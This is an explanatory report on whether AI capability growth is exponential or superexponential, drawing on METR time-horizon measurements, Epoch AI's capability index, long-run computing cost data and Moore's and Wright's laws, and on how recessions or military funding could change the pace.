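# Whether AI progress is accelerating, and how recessions and military funding could change its pace

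## What it means for AI progress to accelerate

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is improvement in what AI models can do and in how cheaply they do it. Most people who follow the field agree that progress has been fast, but they disagree about whether it is getting faster. Two forecasts based on the same model and the same recent trend can differ by years if one assumes a steady pace and the other a rising one.

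The research is also expensive. In *How do you measure an AI boom?*, The Indian Express put spending on data centres and chips at hundreds of billions of dollars. Companies, investors and governments supply this money for their own reasons, and a recession, a stock market crash or a change in military priorities could lead them to spend it on something else.

### Linear, exponential and superexponential growth

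Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, like putting $100 in a drawer each month. Exponential growth adds the same percentage in every period, like a savings account with a fixed interest rate, so the doubling time stays constant. In superexponential growth, the percentage rises over time, as if the bank raised the interest rate every year, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

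Some of the confusion comes from the word "accelerate". A savings account with a fixed interest rate gains more dollars each year than the year before, so on an ordinary graph its growth seems to speed up even though the rate hasn't changed. For forecasting, it is more useful to ask whether the percentage rate is rising, and by that standard exponential progress is steady.

The choice of graph can also make acceleration harder to judge. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks their "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes human experts, that a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the time horizon rose from 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for its o3 in early 2025. On an ordinary graph ten centimetres tall, with o3 at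 the top, GPT-2 would sit about 0.03 millimetres above the axis, and the curve would look flat for years before rising steeply.

On a logarithmic scale, equal ratios have equal height, so the step from one minute to two is as tall as the step from one hour to two. The same measurements fall close to a straight line on this scale, with a slope that corresponds to a doubling about every seven months. So one person can say that AI progress follows a straight line and another that it is growing exponentially, and both can be describing the same points.

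The word "linear" can mean different things even within one published analysis. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, compared eight candidate curves and took the logarithm of time horizon before fitting any of them. Its "linear" curve for time horizon is therefore exponential growth in hours, and its "exponential" curve is double-exponential growth, in which the logarithm itself grows exponentially. The comparison also included the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale of model ability that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, but without taking its logarithm, so "linear" there means a constant number of points per year. Even some superexponential growth appears as a straight line if the graph shows one divided by the quantity, so readers need to check the axis before interpreting a straight line.

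A trend can also switch from one exponential to a faster one and then stay there. Epoch AI included this among its candidates, as two separate lines, one for older models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Over a few years, such a switch looks much like superexponential growth, but it leads to a different forecast, because growth would speed up again only after another such change, whereas superexponential growth keeps speeding up.

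### A worked example

Suppose AI models can handle one-hour tasks, and the length of task they can handle doubles every seven months. A working month is about 167 hours, so reaching month-long tasks would take about 7.4 doublings, or about 52 months.

Now let each doubling take 10% less time than the one before, a rule that Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) used in *Timelines Forecast* for the superexponential case of their model. The first doubling takes 7 months, the next 6.3, the next 5.67. The total time for *n* doublings is

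7 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) = 70 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

With *n* at 7.4, this comes to about 38 months. For comparison, the table adds a linear case, in which the length of task the model can complete grows by one hour every seven months. Reaching month-long tasks would then take about 97 years.

| Months from start | Linear (hours) | Exponential (hours) | Superexponential (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
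| 7 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 | 4 | 4.3 |
| 28 | 5 | 16 | 29 |
| 38 | 6.4 | 43 | 172 |
| 52 | 8.4 | 172 | 7,600 |

After 14 months, the last two columns differ by less than a tenth. Real measurements are far less precise than that. METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. Telling the two curves apart therefore requires a long series of measurements, and by the time the series is long enough, the curves already differ by a lot.

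An error in the estimated pace also shifts a forecast far more than an error in the starting point. Kwa and colleagues started from OpenAI's o1, which had a time horizon of 39 minutes, and used a doubling time of 218 days. On those figures, AI would be able to do month-long tasks about 4.8 years after o1's release. If o1's true horizon were half as long, that date would be 0.6 years later, and if the doubling time were twice as long, it would be 4.8 years later.

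The one-hour starting point is roughly METR's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Fifty-two months later is mid-2029, which matches the central estimate of Kwa and colleagues. Models have since improved faster than in the example. After one year, both of its growing curves reach a little over three hours, but METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66, as Lee (2026) reported in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. So seven months should be taken as a round long-run doubling time, not the current pace. The current pace has become hard to measure because, as METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours on its present tasks are unreliable.

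### Why the formula reaches infinity

As the number of doublings grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total time approaches 70 months without passing it. At month 70, the formula gives an infinite task length.

One month earlier, the rule already gives more than a trillion hours, or nearly 700 million working years. The next doubling would then be due in about three days, and somebody would have to design, train and test a better model in that time. The rule stops describing anything people or machines could do long before that point.

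The date when task length becomes infinite also depends heavily on how quickly the doublings shrink. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, instead of 10%, month-long tasks arrive after 44 months and infinitely long ones after 140. At 15%, they arrive after 33 and 47 months. The first date differs by less than a year between these cases, and the second by almost eight years. The 10% was a modelling choice, and Lifland and Jurkovic were divided on whether to use it. Lifland gave exponential and superexponential growth 45% each, Jurkovic leaned slightly towards exponential, and each left 10% for doublings that get longer. (If they lengthen by 10% each time, month-long tasks arrive after about 71 months.) Some kinds of superexponential growth never reach infinity. If the number of doublings per year rose by a fixed amount every year, growth would speed up forever, but task length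 would still be finite on any given day.

Growth tends to fall below the curve as such a date approaches, as world population did. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population over two thousand years and found that the doubling time had been shrinking. The curve reached infinity in late 2026, and they named Friday 13 November as the day, though Time magazine noted that von Foerster did not really believe it would happen. The day passed last month. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, found that growth of this type fits the data well from 1700 to 2000, four decades past the original paper. After 2000 population fell below the curve, and Yakovenko expects it to peak at about 8.2 billion around 2030. Superexponential growth can therefore last for centuries even if the point where its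 formula reaches infinity is worthless as a forecast.

Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI able to do every task a human expert can do, whatever its length, would by definition have an infinite time horizon, without being infinitely capable. If such a system ever arrives, the measured trend must bend upwards first. Lifland and Jurkovic add that, for people at least, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. These are decent reasons to expect the time horizon to grow superexponentially at some stage, but they don't show when this would happen, and part of the bend would reflect the limits of time horizon as a measure.

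### What goes into progress, and what money buys

AI progress has four main inputs: compute, algorithms, researchers and data. Compute is the computing power developers use to train, test and run models, counted in arithmetic operations. Algorithms are the methods developers use, and better ones achieve the same performance with less compute. Researchers find those methods and run experiments. Data is what the models learn from.

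Developers can turn money into compute most directly, by buying chips, buildings and electricity, as long as suppliers can deliver. They can also pay researchers' salaries, but higher spending doesn't quickly increase the number of people with the right skills. For data, developers can pay for licences or for experts to write material. They also train models partly on text that other AI systems generate, so more compute can make up for some of the shortage of data.

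Companies look for better algorithms by paying researchers and buying compute for their experiments, and some of the ideas work. METR tried to estimate the cost of such improvements using a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, each 1% gain in speed took around 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500, and contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed. METR calls the figure very uncertain, and a hobby contest differs greatly from research at a frontier laboratory. But the contest does show that paying for better algorithms means paying for failed attempts too.

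AI models are becoming an input to AI progress, since researchers use them to write code and run experiments. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR reviewed internal data at Anthropic and attributed about 80% of a recent speed-up there to this use and none of it to faster growth in compute. Running the models also takes compute, so this input costs money too.

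A spending cut would leave known methods and installed chips in place but slow the addition of new ones. Exponential growth requires those additions to keep getting larger. Kwa and colleagues cite estimates that the compute used for training doubles every six to ten months. Even if budgets only stopped growing, training compute would fall behind that trend unless cheaper hardware made up the difference. Progress might then depend more on better algorithms.

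A funding shock is a sudden change in the amount or purpose of research money that is not caused by the research itself. Examples include a recession that cuts off investment, a surge of new money, and a government's decision to move its computing budget from open science to weapons, even if the total stays the same. It is not a funding shock when investors leave because models have stopped improving, since the slowdown in research caused the loss of money. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, and an analyst who confuses them will blame the loss of money for a slowdown that had already begun.

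### Human-level machine intelligence

The most distant milestone in many forecasts is human-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, calls it "high-level machine intelligence" and defines it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey told respondents to consider what is feasible, not what would be adopted, and to leave out tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

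"Unaided" in that definition means that no person corrects or finishes the machines' work. The people they are compared with must likewise work without AI help. Otherwise the standard would rise with every new model, because a worker could give the model the tasks it does best and do the rest. Machines would then overtake people working with AI only when the people added nothing.

Test designers already have to account for people's use of AI tools when they measure human performance. For one large set of tasks, METR threw out timed human attempts in which people had used forbidden AI tools. On another set, people had access to AI tools, and Kwa and colleagues warn that those scores may overstate what humans can do.

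HLMI covers every task, including physical ones, and narrower milestones could come well before it. Lifland and Jurkovic's "superhuman coder" is an AI that does the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer, and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every human research engineer. It need not be good at choosing which experiments to run. Automating the whole job of an AI researcher would include that judgement, but not physical work such as surgery or house wiring. A month-long time horizon on software tasks is a narrower milestone still, and at 50% reliability the AI would fail half the time on tasks of that length. These milestones matter for HLMI mainly because they could speed up the research that leads to it.

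Forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues also asked about "full automation of labour", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. That sounds like nearly the same event as HLMI, but the forecast dates were about 70 years later. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption". Lifland and Jurkovic likewise assume no large catastrophe, no imposed slowdown and no serious break in supply chains. A deep enough funding shock could fall outside either set of assumptions, and the published dates would then no longer apply as they stand.

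The remaining questions are whether the evidence shows AI progressing at a steady percentage rate or a rising one, and how much of that progress depends on continued funding.

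## Long-run trends in the cost and performance of computing

Researchers have only a few years of measurements of modern AI, but their records of the cost and speed of computing go back to the nineteenth century. Those records are long enough to test whether growth was exponential or superexponential, and they span two world wars, the Great Depression and many smaller recessions. But computing is only one input to AI, so a steady trend in its cost and speed doesn't guarantee a steady trend in what AI can do.

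### The price of a calculation since 1850

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compared 253 devices, from hand calculation and the abacus to the personal computers of 2006. He set one unit of speed as that of a person working by hand, who can add two five-digit numbers in about seven seconds and multiply them in about 80. He measured mechanical calculators by how long they took to add, early computers by formulas that combined arithmetic speed with features such as memory, and recent computers by standard sets of test programs. He then calculated the inflation-adjusted cost of each unit of computing, including the cost of running the machine.

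Between 1850 and 2006, the price of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion, and nearly all of the fall came after the Second World War. The best-fitting date for the break in the trend is 1944, although neighbouring years fit almost as well. The table converts Nordhaus's estimates for each period into halving times.

| Period | Fall in price per year | Time for the price to halve |
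|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% (not distinguishable from zero) | over a century |
| 1945–1955 | 36% | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 35% | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 30% | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 19% | 39 months |
| 1985–1995 | 52% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 46% | 14 months |

The halving times in the last column lengthened for forty years after the war, dropped to less than a year and then lengthened slightly. Superexponential growth would have made them shrink steadily. The pattern looks more like two jumps, around 1945 and 1985, with fairly steady or slowing progress in between. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown in the middle.

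The early figures are weak. Nordhaus found data on 32 technologies from before 1940 and considered only 12 of them reasonably reliable. Estimates for the same early machine can differ by a factor of three. An index that joins so many different tests could also drift over time, so he had a colleague run 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions on a modern personal computer. In this test, the computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person, very close to the index's estimate of 410 billion given that the index joins measurements across a century and a half.

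### Testing for superexponential growth

Koh and Magee assembled a broader set of records in 2006, covering calculation, information storage (from punched cards to optical disks) and information transport (from single cables to optical ones). For each of these three tasks, they tracked raw performance and performance per dollar, counting only machines that beat every earlier one. They assumed exponential growth and estimated its rate for each of the six series.

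Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested that assumption on the same data. They fitted a family of curves in which performance *y* at time *t* is

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ).

When λ is close to zero, this becomes ordinary exponential growth. When λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by a fixed amount every year, 0.69 times the size of λ. If λ is −0.1, the doubling time falls by about 25 days a year, so a doubling time of two years would reach zero after 29 years. The formula then gives infinite performance, as in the earlier population example.

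λ was negative and statistically significant in all six series, so Nagy and colleagues rejected constant exponential growth, but they could not determine what should replace it. Two exponentials joined at a break scored slightly better than the smooth curve in five of the six series, but the differences were too small to choose between them. A long slow period followed by a fast one would also make λ negative, and Nordhaus found roughly that pattern around the war. The date at which each curve reached infinity was too uncertain to be useful.

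The long record is therefore good evidence that computing progress sped up at some point since the nineteenth century. Forecasters need to know whether it was still speeding up at the end of the record, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil (2001) drew a bolder conclusion from similar data in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He argued that technology is an evolutionary process that speeds up because people use the best tools of one stage to build the next. He also argued that people put more resources into improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. In his account, any particular method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limits, and a different method then takes over.

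Kurzweil's main evidence was a chart of 49 famous calculators and computers from the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The machines used five successive technologies: mechanical devices, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected integrated circuits to reach their limit by 2019 and a sixth technology to follow.

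Kurzweil also estimated that the overall pace of technical progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. A pace that doubles every decade is ordinary exponential growth in the sense used here. The stronger claim, that the growth rate itself keeps rising, rests largely on the computing chart, and the early part of that chart conflicts with Nordhaus's data. The median cost in Nordhaus's sample fell less than fourfold between 1900–39 and the 1940s, whereas doubling performance per dollar every three years would have produced around a 300-fold improvement. Part of the gap may be due to Kurzweil choosing famous machines, while Nordhaus took the median of every device he could find.

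Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies forecasting, objected in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that growth in nature follows S-curves, starting slowly, speeding up, then leveling off as it approaches a limit. The early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential. Kurzweil's answer is that each method of computing does follow an S-curve, but the next one starts before progress stalls. That fits the history of computing so far, but five methods are a small sample from which to conclude that a new one will always be ready in time.

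Modis also objected to the lists of historical milestones that Kurzweil used to extend his law back beyond computing. Someone has to decide which events count, and recent events are easier to remember. Kurzweil had plotted lists from 15 different sources in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, and the gaps between milestones shrank towards the present in all of them. So he didn't just pick one convenient list, but if all the lists favour recent events, combining them doesn't remove the bias.

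In *Appendix L*, a commentary on Kurzweil's work, Bess argues that exponential growth cannot continue in practice and that Kurzweil's doublings, taken literally, soon lead to absurd results. Kurzweil wrote that growth rates would stay finite, though extraordinarily large. Bess's objection matters a great deal for predictions about the end of the century, but much less for predictions about the next ten years.

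Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011) that scientific progress slows as a subject advances, because each further step requires more specialised knowledge. They called this the "complexity brake" and applied it mainly to the human brain, which they thought researchers would have to understand in detail before they could build human-level software. Kurzweil replied that the genome contains too little information for the brain's basic design to be that complex. Developers have since built very capable AI without a detailed understanding of the brain, so that part of the argument now looks weak. There is much better evidence for the general idea that each advance takes more work than the last, most clearly in computer chips.

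### More researchers for each doubling

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year. He later revised the period to two years, and the pattern became known as Moore's law. This is steady exponential growth, but Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are ideas getting harder to find?* that the doubling takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

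The working paper version of "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" added up research spending at 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers around the world, then divided it by the wage of highly educated workers to estimate how many researchers the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while chip density kept growing at about 35% a year on a continuously compounded basis, so density growth per researcher halved about every ten years. The estimated increase in researchers depends on whose spending is counted. It is 8-fold on the narrowest industry-wide measure, 26-fold on a broad one, and 347-fold for Intel alone, because Intel was tiny in 1971.

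A comment in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questioned whether this should surprise anyone. By the time of the study, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. Doubling that density again is a far larger task than the first doubling, and according to the comment, there is no reason to treat steady exponential growth as the normal case. That is a fair criticism of the phrase "harder to find", but it doesn't change the practical point and arguably strengthens it, because if exponential growth isn't the normal case, somebody has to pay to keep it going.

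At the level of difficulty reached by 2014, the research effort of 1971 would have increased chip density by about 2% a year. A steep rise in spending kept the line on the chart straight, so claims that a smooth trend would continue without the money should be treated with caution.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Economists use "Moore's law" in a wider sense too, for any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage per year. If *c* is the cost of one unit and *t* is time,

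c(t) = c₀ × e^(−mt),

where c₀ is the starting cost and *m* is the rate of decline. Only time appears on the right-hand side. Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft manufacturing, proposed a different rule in 1936. Under Wright's law, cost depends on *x*, the total number of units that manufacturers have ever made:

c(x) = B × x^(−w).

Here *B* is the cost of the first unit and *w* sets how quickly costs fall with experience. Every doubling of total production cuts the cost by the same percentage, which is 20% if *w* is 0.32.

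Now suppose total production grows exponentially at a rate *g*, so that x = A × e^(gt). Putting this into Wright's formula gives

c(t) = B × A^(−w) × e^(−wgt),

which is Moore's law with *m* equal to *w* times *g*. Both laws then predict the same costs on the same dates, and no amount of cost data can separate them.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six forecasting rules on 62 technologies, including transistors, chemicals, solar panels and beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. The researchers made forecasts using only the data up to a given past date, then compared them with what happened. Wright's law did best, and Moore's law came close behind. A rule that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast badly, so they dropped it from the final comparison. Total production had grown roughly exponentially for almost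 every technology, which explains why the two laws performed so similarly.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, worked out that Wright's law could forecast better when production growth has varied a lot in the past, because only then can an analyst see how costs respond to it. They also warned that causation can run the other way. People buy more of something when it gets cheaper, so falling costs can increase production even if manufacturers learn nothing from experience.

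The two laws make sharply different predictions once production stops growing exponentially. Suppose manufacturers have made 100 units in total, 50 of them in the past year, and that the total has doubled annually while the cost has fallen 20% with each doubling. The table gives the cost after five more years as a share of today's cost. The last column shows the case where half of the past decline came from time and half from experience.

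| Production over the next five years | Moore's law | Wright's law | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total keeps doubling every year | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Output stays at 50 units a year | 33% | 67% | 47% |
| Output drops to 25 units a year | 33% | 77% | 50% |

A recession that stopped chip purchases from growing would not change the price trend under Moore's law, but under Wright's law it would eliminate about half of the expected improvement. Halving output as well would add fairly little to that loss.

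Jurvetson (2009), a technology investor, argued in *Transcending Moore's Law* that progress in computing depends on time, and that the Great Depression, the world wars and various recessions made no meaningful difference to the long-run trend. Long-run charts are a poor test of this claim, although they appear to support it, because short delays barely show on them. Nordhaus's price series spans about 43 halvings. On a chart ten centimetres tall, a two-year stall in the 1960s would have moved the line by only about two millimetres, yet a two-year delay would matter a lot to anyone forecasting AI in the 2030s. Nordhaus's figures also contradict the claim about war, since the largest break in his series came in the mid-1940s, when armed forces wanted machines for work such as calculating the paths of shells. Before that break, there was so little progress that the Depression had almost no trend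 to interrupt.

The war also provides a better test of whether experience or the passage of time lowers costs. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) studied American military production between 1940 and 1945. Battlefield needs, rather than falling prices, drove demand, and production rose quickly and then dropped, so it did not simply grow with time. For example, Ford began making the M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and cut output sharply the next spring, yet the labour needed for each car kept falling. The study combined 152 monthly series on labour productivity with cost data for more than 500 products and price indices for military contracts. It attributed about half of the fall in costs to experience and about half to the passage of time.

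That result supports the last column of the table, with some caveats. The effect of experience varied widely between products. An earlier study of Boeing's B-17 bomber plant found that productivity stopped improving once production slowed, though Lafond and colleagues did not find this pattern in general. Armoured cars are also very different from chips. Much of the improvement in chip making comes from research and expensive new factories, which firms pay for partly out of sales. A fall in demand could therefore slow progress even if workers learned nothing from making more chips. Jurvetson's view that money makes no difference looks hard to defend after these results and those of Bloom and colleagues, but a complete halt in progress when spending stops growing looks just as unlikely.

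### How fast forecasts go wrong

Even without a change in funding, a trend in costs never runs perfectly straight. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated progress as a random walk with drift. The logarithm of cost, *y*, moves each year by a constant amount μ plus a random shock *n*:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ.

In this random walk model, a shock has a permanent effect on costs. If costs fall less than expected one year, the next forecast starts from the higher level, whereas an ordinary trend line assumes that costs will return to the old path. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

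The expected squared error of a forecast made τ years ahead, from *m* past yearly changes, is then roughly

K² × (τ + τ²/m),

where *K* is the typical size of the yearly shocks. The first term, τ, comes from new shocks that pile up after the forecast. The second comes from error in the estimated trend, and it grows with the square of the time ahead. With only five yearly changes to go on, the error in the trend contributes as much as new shocks in a five-year forecast and twice as much in a ten-year one. Forecasts of AI capability usually rest on records about that short.

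Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 improving technologies, using more than 6,000 forecasts of up to 20 years. The errors grew with time as the formula predicts, but were larger than predicted. The formula fit the errors well once they assumed that part of each shock carries over to the next year, so that a 10% setback tends to be followed by another of about 6%. Over long periods, progress was also slightly below the forecasts, though they had too little long-range data to be confident of this. Technologies that improved quickly had larger shocks.

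For transistors, their estimates imply a price fall of about 150-fold in ten years, with a typical error of about threefold in either direction. At that rate, a threefold fall takes a little over two years, so a ten-year forecast of when transistors would reach a given price would typically have been early or late by about that much.

Under the random walk model, if a temporary funding cut during a recession sets computing back by one year and the old rate of progress then returns, every later milestone arrives a year late. Whether the old rate returns depends on what happened to the factories and research teams in the meantime, which the model does not cover.

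### AI chips and memory shortages

Nordhaus's series ends in 2006, before developers trained AI on specialised chips. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips grows by about 30% a year, doubling roughly every 32 months. This is far slower than the doubling every 11 to 14 months in Nordhaus's last two periods, although the two measures are not strictly comparable.

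Cheaper chips can therefore account for only a small part of the growth in training compute, which has doubled every six to ten months. Most of the rest came from buying more chips and running training for longer. If budgets stopped growing and chips kept improving at the same rate, training compute would grow by about 30% a year instead of 130% to 300%. Under Wright's law, even the 30% might fall, because chip makers would be increasing their output more slowly.

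Shortages can raise the price of compute. AI chips need large amounts of fast memory, and AI data centres compete for memory with makers of phones and personal computers. In November 2025, Reuters reported that Samsung had raised the prices of some memory chips by up to 60% since September. An increase like that doesn't necessarily make compute more expensive. If memory were a fifth of the cost of an AI system, its price would have to rise by 150% to cancel out one year of improvement in the chips. But the rent for AI chips can rise faster than the cost of making them, because owners can charge more when chips are scarce.

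Memory prices have long been erratic. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the price of DRAM, the standard computer memory, fell by about 36% in a typical year, but the yearly shocks were nearly as large as the trend. On those figures, the price should rise in about one year in eight, and a 60% rise that lasted a full year should occur in around one year in a hundred.

Shortages can pass, as one did for solar panels. Their prices rose in the 2000s, partly because materials became more expensive, and Nagy and colleagues reported that industry experts expected the rise to be short-lived. By 2013 a watt of solar capacity cost 82 cents, and the long-run decline of about 10% a year had resumed. Memory makers can likewise respond to high prices by building factories, but these take years to build, and memory makers will only invest in them if they expect AI companies to keep buying.

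## Whether benchmark scores show AI improving faster

Trends in chips and spending track only the inputs to AI. To measure how good the resulting models are, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A single benchmark can track only a short stretch of progress, because weak models all score close to zero and strong ones all score close to 100%. To track progress over a longer stretch, researchers either combine benchmarks, as in Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), or use a unit that applies to both easy and hard tasks, such as the time humans take to complete them, which is the basis of METR's time horizon.

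### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Examiners often have to compare pupils who sat different papers, and they use a method called item response theory to do it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, applied the method to about 200 models and 40 benchmarks. They gave each model one number for its capability, *C*, and each benchmark two numbers, a difficulty *D* and a slope α. The expected score is then

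score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 1, a model scores 73% when its capability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% at two units above, and 98% at four. Going from 88% to 98% takes the same gain in capability as going from 50% to 88%. When the slope is steep, scores rise from low to high over a narrow range of capability.

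A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known benchmark scores. Models don't need to have taken the same benchmarks, as long as the sets they took overlap enough. New results can change the estimated capabilities of older models, because the fit estimates everything together.

The formula uses only the gap between capability and difficulty, so adding ten to every *C* and *D* would not change its result. Epoch AI sets the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An earlier version of the scale put GPT-5 at 2.7, as the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out. A score of 165 is therefore 15 points higher than a score of 150, but it doesn't mean that the model is 10% better.

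### How METR measures time horizon

METR's current set has 228 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to do many of the tasks against the clock and estimates the time for the rest. Each model tries each task several times. METR then fits a curve to the results, with the formula that METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out. Slightly rearranged, the chance of success *p* on a task that takes a person time *t* is

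p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). An *h* of 12 hours and a β of 0.6 give an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours, close to METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6. Success follows the same S-curve as in the ECI, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. METR bases difficulty on how long people take to do the tasks, whereas Epoch AI infers it from how well the models do.

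METR's seven-month doubling time for 2019 to 2025 came from its original set of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set. The table compares the doubling times.

| Models released from | Original tasks | Larger set |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not retest models from before 2023, so the top right figure uses their original scores. A time horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold in a year, and one that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold. The trend since 2023 also steepened when METR changed the tasks, because estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

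The doubling time gets shorter as the starting date gets later. A sudden speedup around 2024 would produce this pattern, because a line fitted across it averages the slower and faster periods. A continuously rising pace would too.

METR has too few long tasks to measure the newest models accurately. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a METR researcher counted 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, which is why its estimated time horizon of 12 hours has a wide range. Replying to the critical post *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, METR agreed that the model's real horizon was beyond what it could measure accurately. The latest update to METR's results page, in May 2026, added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and the warning about measurements above 16 hours. That result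 understates the model's ability, because METR tested an early version that the statistician Alexander Barry says was notably less capable than the one Anthropic announced in April.

### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

In an April 2026 study, Epoch AI tested four measures for acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, one it built from several mathematics benchmarks, and one it built from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, *y* is the score, *t* is the time in years since the earliest data point, and the other letters are parameters estimated from the data.

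| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Two separate straight lines | One pace for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Piecewise line | A line with at most one bend | Constant, or changes once on a date the fit selects |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount every year |
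| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | Rises, at a rate that depends on *p* |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at time t₀ |

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI tested each curve on scores later than those used to fit it. For the ECI, it first fitted the curves to the scores of models released up to June 2024 and measured their errors on later scores. It then added the remaining models one at a time, refitting the curves and measuring the errors again each time. The main test was the typical error over the six months after each cut-off, a period Epoch AI chose in advance.

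The two separate lines did best across the ECI, time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as other models. The result held when Epoch AI changed which models it counted, for example by using only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

On WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best. Epoch AI suggested that developers have not trained their models to work within the benchmark's tight limits on attempts and tools, so progress there may really have stayed steady. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year before the change, so a break would be hard to detect.

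"Reasoning" is also a loose label for several changes that developers made within a few months. They used more compute to produce each answer, had models write out their reasoning, and relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward for success. The study dates the speed-up to that period but can't separate the effects of these changes.

Several of the accelerating curves did almost as well as the two lines. Epoch AI tested this by leaving out one data point or a tenth of the data at a time and counting how often another curve then did better. As with the earlier example of month-long tasks, steady and accelerating curves stay close together at first. Suppose one index rises by a steady 14 points a year and another speeds up evenly from 12 to 16 points a year over two years. They are never more than one point apart, which is less than the typical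 uncertainty of two or three points in either direction in a single model's ECI score. If the second index kept speeding up at the same rate, it would be eight points ahead after another two years, or about seven months of progress at the steady pace.

### One change of pace or a curve that keeps bending

Epoch AI updated the analysis in September 2026 and found that the best ECI score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The thirteen reasoning models that set new records between September 2024 and June 2026 all lie within about two points of a straight line.

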